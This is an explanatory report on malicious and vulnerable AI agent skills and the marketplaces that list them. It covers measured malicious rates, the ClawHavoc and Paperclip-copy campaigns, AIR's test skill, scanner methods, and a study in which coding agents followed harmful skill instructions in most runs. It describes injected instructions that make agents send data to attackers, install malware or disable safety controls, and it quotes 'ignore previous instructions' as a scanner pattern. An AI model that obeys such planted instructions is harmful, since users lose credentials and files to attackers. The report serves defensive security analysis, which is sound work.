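The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, shows how far the word "official" can mislead. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. This supports the premise about origin. But the registry's operators leave security scanning of the code to others, and its *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The operators remove malware but deliberately keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A server's listing in the official registry therefore does not imply approval. The registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) recommend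 that users evaluate whether each server suits their intended use, so users have to establish the last premise of the argument themselves.

Companies attach similar disclaimers to a lot of good software, so the clauses are poor evidence that the skills in a catalogue are dangerous. But they do show that an organisation cannot treat a listing as a promise. If an employee justifies installing a skill by saying that the marketplace checked it, the organisation still needs to find out what the operator checked, and in which version.

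### The case for relying on official sources

Choosing skills from well-known publishers is still sensible. An accounting company that used a skill to steal invoices would risk its whole business for a small gain. An anonymous publisher has much less to lose and can return under a new name the next day.

A known publisher is also easier to hold to account. Customers can find its address, may have a contract with it, and can take it to court. Directory rules help with accountability, though they reveal little about any particular skill. OpenAI requires publishers to provide contact details for users, and Anthropic requires verified contact information.

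Faults are also more likely to be repaired. Anthropic's terms require developers to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and to investigate them with reasonable care. This matters because the marketplace may not be able to repair the skill itself. On its *Security* page, ClawHub tells people who find a vulnerability in a third-party skill to report it to the publisher or the source repository. A directory can sometimes also affect copies already installed. When a developer withdraws a plugin from Anthropic's directory, users stop receiving updates and may lose their copy.

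The most practical reason is that no organisation can examine everything it uses. Few companies have read the code of their operating system, web browser or accounting software. A company that insisted on fully examining every skill would use very few skills or examine them badly. By favouring publishers with a good record, a company can spend its limited reviewing time where problems are more likely.

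These are good reasons to think a skill from a known publisher is less likely to be malicious. But they concern the publisher and would apply equally to any other skill it released, so they do not establish what this skill's folder contains.

The case is also weaker for mistakes than for deliberate harm. Fear of embarrassment may lead a vendor to test more carefully, but it cannot make the vendor fix a fault it doesn't know about. A company's reputation also doesn't restrain a thief who has taken over its publishing account. The malicious Axios release came from the right publisher and had valid provenance. A publisher suffers for a harmful skill only if someone notices the damage and traces it to the skill, and the invoices may already be gone by then.

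The risk from a skill depends on what it can reach as well as how likely it is to be malicious. Suppose a famous publisher's skill is one-tenth as likely to be malicious as a stranger's. A company runs the stranger's skill in an isolated container with one spreadsheet, and the famous publisher's skill on a laptop with access to payroll, where a malicious skill could do a hundred times as much damage. With these invented figures, the expected loss from malice is ten times as high for the famous publisher's skill.

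## How common malicious and vulnerable skills are

The expected loss from a skill depends partly on how likely it is to be malicious, which researchers have been trying to measure since December 2025. One team confirmed that 0.16% of the skills it collected were malicious, a security company put the share on another marketplace at 11.9%, and a third group found a "vulnerability" in 26.1% of the skills it examined. All three figures can be right because the studies counted different things in different places.

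### Malicious, vulnerable and flagged skills

A malicious skill is built to harm users or misuse their access. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill deliberately written to instruct agents to send the attacker a blind copy of every message, without asking the user or mentioning it in conversation.

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, although its author meant no harm. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that ran every few hours without supervision and fetched new versions of its instructions from the Moltbook website. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, point out that this let the site's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, take over the agents of 1.5 million users.

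A flagged skill has only matched a pattern that a scanner or reviewer looks for. It may be malicious, vulnerable or sound. Reading saved passwords is a suspicious pattern, for example, but a password manager has to do it. In tests, Liu, Chen and colleagues found 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious. Most were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

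An organisation that finds a malicious skill has to remove it and work out what the skill has already taken. The organisation can often repair and keep a vulnerable skill. Someone has to read a flagged skill before the organisation knows which response it needs. A rate that combines malicious, vulnerable and flagged skills therefore gives a security team little idea of how much trouble to expect.

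### A vulnerability in one skill out of four

The 26.1% figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from SkillsMP and skills.rest, another catalogue of skills from public repositories. After removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, they ran an automated scanner on the remaining 31,132, which found at least one vulnerability in 8,126. The most common types were patterns that could send data to outsiders (13.3% of skills) and patterns that could give a skill more access than its stated purpose required (11.8%).

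The researchers use "vulnerability" to cover deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm. They say their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Even a skill that installs a software library without specifying an exact version counts, though only as low-severity. The 26.1% is therefore best read as the share of skills that were flagged.

The scanner found vulnerabilities in 67.4% of the security-testing skills in the researchers' category analysis, but they caution that this rate includes legitimate features as well as real weaknesses. For example, a skill that tests whether a website can be broken into will contain code for breaking into websites.

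About 5.2% of all the skills, roughly 1,600, had high-severity patterns that the researchers describe as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The true share of malicious skills could be higher, since 7,353 of the listings they first collected led to deleted repositories, and malicious skills are probably more likely than others to have been deleted. It could also be far lower if most of the suspicious patterns have innocent explanations.

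### 157 confirmed cases in 98,380 skills

In January 2026, an overlapping team (Liu, Chen and colleagues) re-examined the same two catalogues and required much stronger proof. They found suspicious patterns in 4,287 of 98,380 skills (4.4%). They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then examined each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the whole collection.

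That is less than a thirtieth of the 5.2% from the month before. Most of the gap must come from the different standards of proof, because the two collections came from the same catalogues only a few weeks apart, though they are not identical and the earlier one excluded duplicates. Patterns that a scanner flags as strongly suggesting malicious intent usually turn out not to be malicious, or at least cannot be proven to be.

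The 0.16% is a lower bound, as the researchers acknowledge. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing harm would have gone undetected. To check for missed attacks, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious. About 1.9% of these were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same share holds for all 4,130, about 80 more skills were malicious, and the overall rate rises to 0.24%.

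A further 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, behaviour that the test did not set off. They do not say how many of these would do harm once triggered. If all of them did, which is very unlikely, the rate would be about 4.2%. This shows how much of the uncertainty comes from code that nobody saw running.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), all built from a single template and presented as the products of different companies. Without that publisher, the confirmed rate would be 0.07%. A single person with a script can therefore more than double the rate for two large catalogues, so the rate is a poor indicator of how many attackers there are.

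Attackers put most of the harmful material in SKILL.md, which contained 84.2% of the 632 separate problems in the 157 confirmed cases. Only 8.5% were in executable code. One attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost word for word and added three lines to its 484, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The addition would have been obvious in a comparison with the original, but a user who had only the copy would have had to notice three ordinary-looking lines among nearly 500.

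The catalogues removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

### ClawHavoc

The best-known attack on a skill marketplace took place on ClawHub in early 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

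The campaign's skills were advertised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos, trading on prediction markets or keeping other software up to date. Their professional-looking documentation included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first, and that program was malware. On Macs it stole saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version recorded what the user typed.

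The Decoder reported that the infected skills often contained no malicious code, only instructions to download and run files from elsewhere, so a reviewer who searched a skill's folder for malware could have found none.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the malware-checking service detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in the few days up to 2 February. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious.

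By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to about 7.7%. *SkillGate* (2026) gives a February figure of 1,184 malicious skills, which it says security researchers "reportedly found". This figure is second-hand and may include skills unrelated to ClawHavoc.

*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for the claim that the campaign planted over 800 skills, which made up roughly 20% of the marketplace. The number of skills agrees with Koi's, but the percentage does not. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, the marketplace would have held about 4,000, which is close to its size at the start of February. Most likely, someone divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

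Without the 335 skills from the campaign, Koi's first audit found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. This is close to the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues found on the GitHub-based catalogues. Apart from that one campaign, ClawHub may not have been much more dangerous than those catalogues, though the campaign still put users at risk that week, such as those searching for a wallet tracker.

### Another count of the same marketplace

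Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. They confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. Eight of these were still available when they published their report two days later.

This is lower than Koi's 11.9% for the same marketplace at about the same time, but the Snyk researchers counted only skills that a person had confirmed, and they did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. The scanner had found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's figure. The two companies may therefore have been looking at much the same set of skills and differed mainly in how much checking they required before counting a skill.

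They also scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues, though less serious weaknesses were fairly common. Nine skills brought in third-party material, such as web pages or forum posts, where an attacker could plant instructions for the agent. Five handled passwords or access keys carelessly. On ClawHub the corresponding rates were 17.7% and 7.1%.

The researchers compared the most popular skills on skills.sh with every skill on ClawHub, and they warn that this makes it hard to compare the marketplaces. The skills.sh sample is also small. If 1.9% of the skills on skills.sh were malicious, a random 100 would still include none about 15% of the time. The result is better evidence that popular skills can be free of obvious malice and still have weaknesses an attacker could use than that skills.sh is safer than ClawHub. The researchers advise users to check "even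 trusted or official skills" for such weaknesses.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main results, including those of a larger and more recent scan. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported in July that researchers at the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious tools. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* gives the numbers.

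| Source | Skills examined | When | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on SkillsMP and skills.rest | December 2025 | Scanner found a vulnerability of any kind | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on SkillsMP and skills.rest | January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test, confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Early 2026 | Malicious in Koi's judgement | 11.9% |
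| Koi, update | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | To 16 February 2026 | Malicious in Koi's judgement | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | To 3 February 2026 | Scanner found a critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | To 3 February 2026 | Malicious payload confirmed by a person | 1.9% |
| Paubox, on the larger scan | Nearly 900,000 published skills | To May 2026 | Malicious in the researchers' judgement | About 0.3% |

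The standard of proof makes a large difference to the measured rate. For the same set of ClawHub skills, the Snyk researchers got 13.4% when they counted the scanner's findings and 1.9% when they counted their own confirmations.

The share of skills found to be malicious depends on the marketplace, because attackers go where they expect victims. OpenClaw users were attractive targets because many had connected their agents to their email, calendars and messages. SkillsMP and skills.rest presumably list many skills that people wrote only for their own use, which lower the malicious share by adding to the total without adding many attacks.

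The share of malicious skills a survey finds also depends on its timing, because attackers upload skills in batches. A survey of ClawHub before the ClawHavoc uploads would have found very few malicious skills, and one after their removal might have found few again.

The choice of figure can greatly change a risk assessment. If a company installed 20 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 3% with a malicious share of 0.16%, and about 92% with a share of 11.9%. But people don't choose skills at random, and an attacker may name a skill after a popular search to get more installs. The chance of picking a malicious skill could therefore be well above or below the malicious share of listings.

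Paubox reports that the number of malicious skills in the large scan grew fivefold between March and May 2026, from around 600 to more than 3,000. Over the same period, the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. These figures don't measure whether attacks became more successful.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that the company analysed 35,878 submitted skills for the third part of its series *From Automation to Infection*. People sometimes submit files to a malware-checking service because they find them suspicious, so an organisation could not use the share of malicious skills in this sample as the rate for a marketplace, even though the sample is large.

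None of these studies gives a rate for the skills in vendors' own directories. Liu, Chen and colleagues left out official, curated collections, and they caution that their results may not apply to skills shared privately or used inside companies. Malicious skills may well be rarer in a directory that screens its publishers, but these figures don't show that, and ClawHub's 11.9% is not evidence that a vendor's catalogue is dangerous.

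### ClawHub and other sources since February

OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal after the discovery of the malicious skills, according to The Decoder. Attacks continued, and on 25 June *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new group of malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

The attackers' methods had changed little. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing detection tools, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attacker used a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a more varied set of 82 skills that each hid an attack behind a harmless purpose. Malicious installers were again the largest group, but only 41% of the set. Others switched off safety controls, intercepted the user's messages or sent the user's queries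 through a server that the attacker controlled.

Most of the known attacks on ClawHub use the same trick, which is mildly encouraging because an employee could avoid them by refusing to install extra programs that a skill's instructions call for. The trick could also be common among known attacks because researchers are best at finding a method they already know.

Attackers also spread malicious skills outside marketplaces. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on a campaign that began in July, in which an attacker published supposedly improved copies of popular coding skills. On 26 November, the security firm AIR counted 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks, that still carried the malicious files even though the attacker's original account was gone.

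The number of listings is also a poor guide to the number of victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. Attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. In a tally of listings, this family counts the same as an equal number of skills that nobody downloaded. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because one person can download a skill many times.

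### Whether the agent refuses a harmful skill

Companies may not be able to rely on an agent to notice and refuse a harmful instruction in a skill. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 2,826 harmful skill files to test two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Gemini CLI followed the harmful instruction in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 71.6% to 74.0%. The ranges reflect two ways of counting.

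The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 112 of 5,629 completed runs (1.99%). When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent never mentioned the harmful step, or mentioned it and then moved on to something else. Qwen Code also skipped the step in 74 runs because it seemed irrelevant to the task. An organisation can't rely on such luck, because an attacker can hide the harmful step inside the work the user asked for, which leaves the agent no reason to skip it.

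The agents differed most on commands that send data to outsiders. Gemini CLI followed 95.5% of these and Qwen Code 38.5%, so the same skill can be much riskier with one agent than with another.

These percentages mostly measure what the agents said they would do. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent declared that it would carry out the harmful command, and they confirmed that a command had run in only one case. They attribute this to their test environment, which restricted the agents and stopped each run after two minutes. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the declared commands would have worked.

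The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. Yang and colleagues had three language models judge the records of each run, and for Qwen Code the judges agreed no more often than chance. One judge's labels gave a rate of 22.4%, and another's gave 94.8%. Qwen Code often acknowledged the harmful step without clearly committing to it, which makes its records hard to classify. After a person labelled a sample of the disputed runs, the estimate was 70.9% (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.7%).

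Each agent ran only one model in the tests, Gemini 3 Flash in one and Qwen3-Coder-Plus in the other, and newer models may refuse more often. Both agents could also act without approval, so the results don't show how often an employee who saw the command first would have stopped it.

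## Names, badges, stars and download counts

Agents seldom refuse a harmful skill, so a lot depends on which skill someone installs. People often choose a skill assuming it comes from the publisher it appears to come from, which is the first premise of the argument from "official" to "safe".

A catalogue page can make it hard to tell who is behind a skill, because it may not distinguish between four parties: the company whose product the skill works with, the account that wrote the skill, the owner of the repository that holds the files, and the marketplace that lists them. When a vendor publishes a skill for its own product from its own repository, the first three are the same, and users get used to treating them as one. But anyone can write a skill for Google's tools, just as anyone can write a book about Excel. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* adds that skill names are not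 reserved for one publisher, and that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official" unless the marketplace stops them.

### AIR's test skill

All four parties were different in an experiment that the security company AIR made public on 22 June 2026. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviews a user about their brand and then builds a simple promotional web page. The skill named Stitch, a real design tool from Google, as the technology behind it. AIR's researchers said preparation took less than an hour.

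They submitted the skill to wshobson/agents, a public GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars (GitHub users star a project to bookmark it). A few days later the skill was in the collection, and skills.sh listed it from there. According to The Hacker News, AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read a skill's files.

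The skill sent agents to a web page for setup instructions. The page's address contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the instructions to have agents run a script that only sent AIR the user's email address. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and every scanner the company tried had passed it.

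### What the skill's trust signals were worth

The mention of Google was accurate in that the skill was about using Stitch, but it was not evidence that Google had written the skill or even knew of it. A user could have checked for a connection by looking for a link to the skill from Google's own Stitch page.

The skill's inclusion in a well-known collection was slightly better evidence that it could be trusted, because someone other than AIR had agreed to include it. But users could not judge the contributor's reputation from that person's. The skills.sh listing *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows the repository, its stars, the number of installs and the date the skill first appeared, but not the contributor. Another directory's page, *wshobson/brand-landingpage* on awesomeskills.dev, puts the repository owner's account name before the skill's name, where many readers would expect the author's.

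The stars were no evidence about this skill, because GitHub users had given them to a collection of 156 skills, in most cases presumably before AIR's was added. Directories routinely show a repository's star count on each skill inside it. For example, *Brand Landingpage* (2026), the page for AIR's skill on the independent directory Claude Code Marketplaces, lists two different Vercel skills with the same 26,600 stars because they share a repository.

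Several directories added their own notes, scores or labels. Claude Code Marketplaces published a favourable editor's note about the brand interview. A review on the registry Tessl gave the skill 19 out of 20 for its description and 16 out of 16 for its structure. The skill was competently written, so AIR probably earned those scores, but they don't cover who wrote it. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* carries the label "Audited by: claude". Presumably Anthropic's model produced the audit, but a hurried reader could think Anthropic had approved the skill.

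### How much of AIR's account others could confirm

AIR sells security products and was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills, so it had a commercial reason to make existing marketplaces look unsafe. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the public GitHub records and found the pull request in which AIR submitted the skill, its review and the file itself. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed the test. These records support the part of AIR's account most relevant to trust signals, that an outsider's skill got into a respected collection and stayed there.

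The Hacker News attributes to AIR, without independent confirmation, the figure of 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts and the claim that the company could have taken full control of every agent. Sequoia Capital repeats the figure in *Partnering with Air*, its announcement that it was backing the company, but an investor's repetition adds no evidence.

Public install counters show totals similar to AIR's number. The skill's pages on Claude Code Marketplaces and skills.sh show 20,200 and 27,500 installs, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 30,624. These figures make it believable that the skill spread widely, but they don't confirm AIR's number. AIR says it counted agents by the email addresses they sent back, and an agent would send one only if somebody used the skill after the page had changed. People often install things and never use them, so one would expect far fewer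 agents than installs, but the two counts are surprisingly close. Installs that skills.sh didn't record might explain this, but the public figures aren't enough to tell.

Even if the true number were a tenth of AIR's, about 2,600 agents would have followed instructions from a company their users had probably never heard of.

### Copies under a familiar name

AIR borrowed other people's reputations without copying their work, but Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026) describes an attacker who did both. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai to imitate paperclipai, which makes the AI tool Paperclip, and filled it with a complete copy of paperclipai's repository, including its skills. The attacker also set up a look-alike of Browser Use, another popular AI tool.

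By 5 July, skills.sh showed installs for the copied skills, which still differed from the genuine ones only in the name of the organisation. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. That day the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list, published by an organisation that was nine days old.

The copies also used the marketplace's authority. One of their files contained instructions for agents to treat skills.sh as the "source of truth for versioning, discovery, and updates" and not to convert its links into GitHub addresses, where a user could have noticed the wrong organisation. According to TechRadar, Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, so the attackers may have planned more copies.

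A modified copy of a skill can carry the original's trusted name, even when the original comes from Anthropic. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, added one small function to a copy of Anthropic's official skill for making animated GIFs, which anyone may copy and modify. The function looked like a finishing step for the image, but it downloaded and ran a program. In a controlled test at the security company Cato Networks, that program was real ransomware, MedusaLocker, and it encrypted the files on the test machine after the user had approved the skill once. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude had reviewed the skill's visible code but could not see the code the function would download.

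Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. The company replied that skills are meant to run code, that Claude warns users before running one, and that it is "the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Cherny agrees that skills are meant to run code but objects that users approve a skill based on what they can see, while their approval also covers whatever it fetches later.

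Anthropic's answer is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it depends on users being able to tell which skills deserve trust. Someone who knew the official GIF skill and received the altered copy from a colleague or a social media post would have good reason to think it was the one they trusted. Cherny never released the copy, so the test shows how much damage it could do, but not how many people would have installed it. Real attackers do use the method, including the one who added three lines to the presentation skill.

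### Why a high count is weak evidence

The install counters for the false Paperclip skills had passed 1.7 million in total by 2 August, but that total doesn't represent unique users. In Zenity's earlier figures, from 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six skills together had 46,600, an average of about 7,800 each. The counts would be unlikely to match so closely if people had picked the skills one by one, so most installations probably brought in all six at once. By August, individual skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, so the 1.7 million may represent about 300,000 installations, and even fewer people if some of them installed the skills on several machines or more than once.

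A program can also inflate an install count by running the installer repeatedly. When skills.sh first showed installs for the copied family, three days after the attacker had created the organisation, one skill already had 2,264. Those installs may have come from users who mistook the copy for the original or from the attacker's own machines, and the counter does not distinguish between them. AIR's Instagram advertisement also raised its count. Real people presumably made those installs, but installs gained through advertising reflect the advertiser's budget as much as the product's quality.

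Even if every install comes from a different, honest person, the install count doesn't show whether anyone has examined the skill. Suppose ten programmers read a new skill's files before installing it, and the next 9,990 people install it because others have. The page now shows 10,000 installs, but only ten people have read the files, or none if the first ten didn't read them either. Each person may be acting sensibly, since following the crowd saves time and others have often checked the files.

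Marketplaces can strengthen this effect by ranking popular skills higher, which brings them more users and so a still higher rank. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) used a search ranking based on ClawHub's. It sums a score for how well a skill's text fits the query and a score for popularity, which is 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). Because of the logarithm, each further download adds less than the one before. Going from zero to 579 downloads, the average in their sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, adds more to a skill's score than going from 579 to over 41,000. Under such a formula, using a script to download a new skill a few hundred times would be an easy way to raise its rank.

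### How wording sways rankings and agents

The other part of the ranking depends on text that the skill's author controls. Many search systems turn the query and the skill's text into lists of numbers and rank skills by how similar the lists are. Saha and colleagues took 100 popular ClawHub skills and, without changing the skills' functions, added a short passage to each SKILL.md to make the skill look more relevant to a search term such as "email" or "travel". The passage was about 1% of the average file's length. Using an OpenAI model to compare text this way, they found that the altered version scored higher than the original in 86% of cases.

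The effect on a skill's position was smaller. The altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but they were competing with only the 20 skills in their own category, so about half would have got there anyway. When the researchers tuned the passage against a different model from the one used in the search, about 50% to 62% reached the top ten, and the lower figure is no improvement. An attacker therefore gains most by knowing or guessing which model a marketplace uses.

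Including downloads in the ranking gave some protection, but altered skills with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline 74% of the time. Altered skills with no downloads beat new competitors 94% of the time at launch and only 40% an hour later, after the competitors had collected some downloads.

Sometimes an agent, rather than a person, chooses which skill to use. In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues gave agents a task and two skills that did the same thing, but added a sentence to one skill's description: an exaggeration of its abilities, an appeal to use it, a claim that its maintainers kept it up to date, or a claim that it was trustworthy. Across four models and 2,000 trials for each, agents picked the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Exaggeration and appeals had the largest effect, but unsupported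 claims of trustworthiness also made agents more likely to pick the skill.

These trials probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the two skills differed only in their descriptions, whereas real alternatives also differ in what they do. The four models tested, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, are also no longer the newest. But an attacker who copies a genuine skill creates almost the same conditions as the experiment. If an agent then chooses the copy, that does not show that the copy is better or comes from the right publisher.

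Descriptions like this also exist outside the laboratory. Implexa's *brand frontend* records a skill nearly identical to AIR's, published on ClawHub under another name, whose description includes the words "Preferred over frontend-design". Frontend-design is Anthropic's skill and one of the most installed. ClawHub's scanner marked the near-identical skill as suspicious in April 2026. It is unclear who uploaded that skill or whether AIR was connected to it.

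### When popularity does carry information

Defenders of download counts can fairly argue that most users don't need to be experts. If one user in 10,000 reads the files carefully and reports any problems, a bad skill with enough users will be found out, so the absence of complaints about a popular skill is some evidence that it is safe.

A high download count with no reports of harm can be evidence, within limits, that a skill is safe. Let *q* be the chance that a given user would notice a harmful skill and report it, and *n* the number of users. If users act independently, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in 10,000, a harmful skill would go unreported by 500 users about 95% of the time, but by 26,000 users only about 7% of the time. If someone initially thinks a skill has a 1% chance of being harmful, a lack of reports from 500 users should barely change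 that estimate, while a lack of reports from 26,000 should lower it to less than 0.1%.

All of this depends on *q*, which can't be inferred from a download count. If users can't see the harm, *q* is close to zero, and a lack of complaints is almost no evidence of safety, however many people have downloaded the skill. *q* may also fall as a skill becomes popular, because new users see a high count and assume they don't need to check. A lack of complaints about an earlier version, such as the clean Paperclip copies of early July, is not evidence that a later version is safe.

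Users also need somewhere to report problems and a reason to do so. Claude Code Marketplaces lets people vote on skills, but its page for AIR's skill showed 20,200 installs and no votes. Six well-known skills listed on the same page had between 143,800 and 418,100 installs each, and none had more than ten votes. Users may report problems elsewhere, such as on GitHub, but on this evidence a skill can have many installs and receive almost no feedback.

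A working inspection system can catch malicious software within hours, as happened with two Python packages from the Paperclip attacker. The attacker published them on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, while the skills were trending on skills.sh. Amazon's security service and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported the first package in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they had turned malicious, until Zenity's researchers came across them while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting them.

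The PyPI packages were too new to have a large following when they were caught. People and programs protected users by checking new packages as they arrived and reporting what they found through an established channel. Even so, PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, days after the reports. Saha and colleagues want skill marketplaces to develop a similar system, with community reporting and independent audits alongside central scanning, and to explain publicly why each skill was approved or ranked where it is.

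Popularity therefore means most when a skill's text has stayed the same for a long time, many of its users can read that text, and there is a public record of problems that people reported and the publisher fixed. A security team can check the skill's repository for such a record in a few minutes. Old complaints that the publisher answered are better evidence than a million installs with no complaints, because they show that someone examined the skill.

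## What a security scan or marketplace review shows

ClawHub and skills.sh publish scan results for the skills they list. A scan result shows that at least a program has examined the skill, which is more than downloads and stars usually show. Many users will take a "Pass" to mean that someone competent examined the skill and checked everything that matters, which are the second and third premises of the argument from "official" to "safe".

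A marketplace's reviewer may not be a person. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May. OpenAI models had given the marketplace's final verdict on all of them, using the findings of several scanners.

### How scanners examine a skill

Pattern rules search a skill's files for suspicious phrases and commands, such as "ignore previous instructions" or a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast and produce the same result every time, but they can't distinguish an instruction from a warning against it.

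Code analysis traces what a script does with data. It can follow a password from the line that reads it to the line that sends it to a website, even if the two are far apart, but it can't find a harmful step written in plain English.

Malware databases list files and web addresses already known to be harmful. VirusTotal, for example, collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. A newly written attack may not be in any database yet.

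A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare what the skill claims to do with what it would do. This can catch a harmful request written in ordinary English, but the result depends on the model and can change from one run to the next.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free scanner, combines all of these methods, though the language model is optional. It adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. It recommends "do not install" if the result is above 50. A skill with one medium finding would count as safe, but six are enough for a "do not install", so that recommendation can mean one serious problem or several minor ones.

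NVIDIA says SkillSpector can't examine some content, including text in images and compiled or encrypted code. SkillSpector also doesn't run the skills it scans. Koc and colleagues write that none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it uses a skill. They consider running each skill in isolation the most accurate test, but expensive to do for a whole marketplace.

### Anthropic's scanner

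Anthropic offers a scanner to organisations on its Enterprise plan. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude reads the contents and looks for signs of malice, such as hidden code, transfers of data to an outside service, or instructions that tamper with Claude's safeguards. Most scans take one or two minutes, and the skill stays blocked until the scan finishes.

If a skill passes the scan, it installs without any message. A "warn" result means Claude couldn't fully verify the skill, but the user can still use it after acknowledging a caution banner. A "fail" result means the scan detected malicious content, and Claude blocks the skill.

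An owner, or a member with the right permission, can override some warnings and failures by selecting "Allow anyway". The override applies only to that version of the skill, but it removes the banner for everyone with access. An employee who sees no banner therefore can't tell whether the skill passed the scan or a colleague overrode the result. Administrators can look up the result in their inventory.

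The scanner leaves out a good deal. According to Anthropic, it does not cover:

- skills and plugins that were in the organisation before it switched scanning on
- skills that members create with Claude
- MCP servers, or skills that arrive through a connected MCP server
- organisations with certain data-handling arrangements, such as managing their own encryption keys, having Anthropic retain no data, or using the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health records.

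Skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API or Console are also not scanned. Anthropic tells organisations to rely on human review and version pinning for these skills.

If the finance analyst uploaded the "quarterly-report" skill, the scan would cover its instructions and the copied `reconcile.py`, but not the accounting vendor's `ledger` server. The scan also isn't meant to catch the script's failure to count refunds, which is an honest mistake. Anthropic says a pass means the scan found no sign of a skill built to misuse its access, and that the scan "won't catch a skill that behaves in ways you didn't intend without being malicious". A hospital that used the HIPAA configuration would get no scan, even though its records are among the most sensitive.

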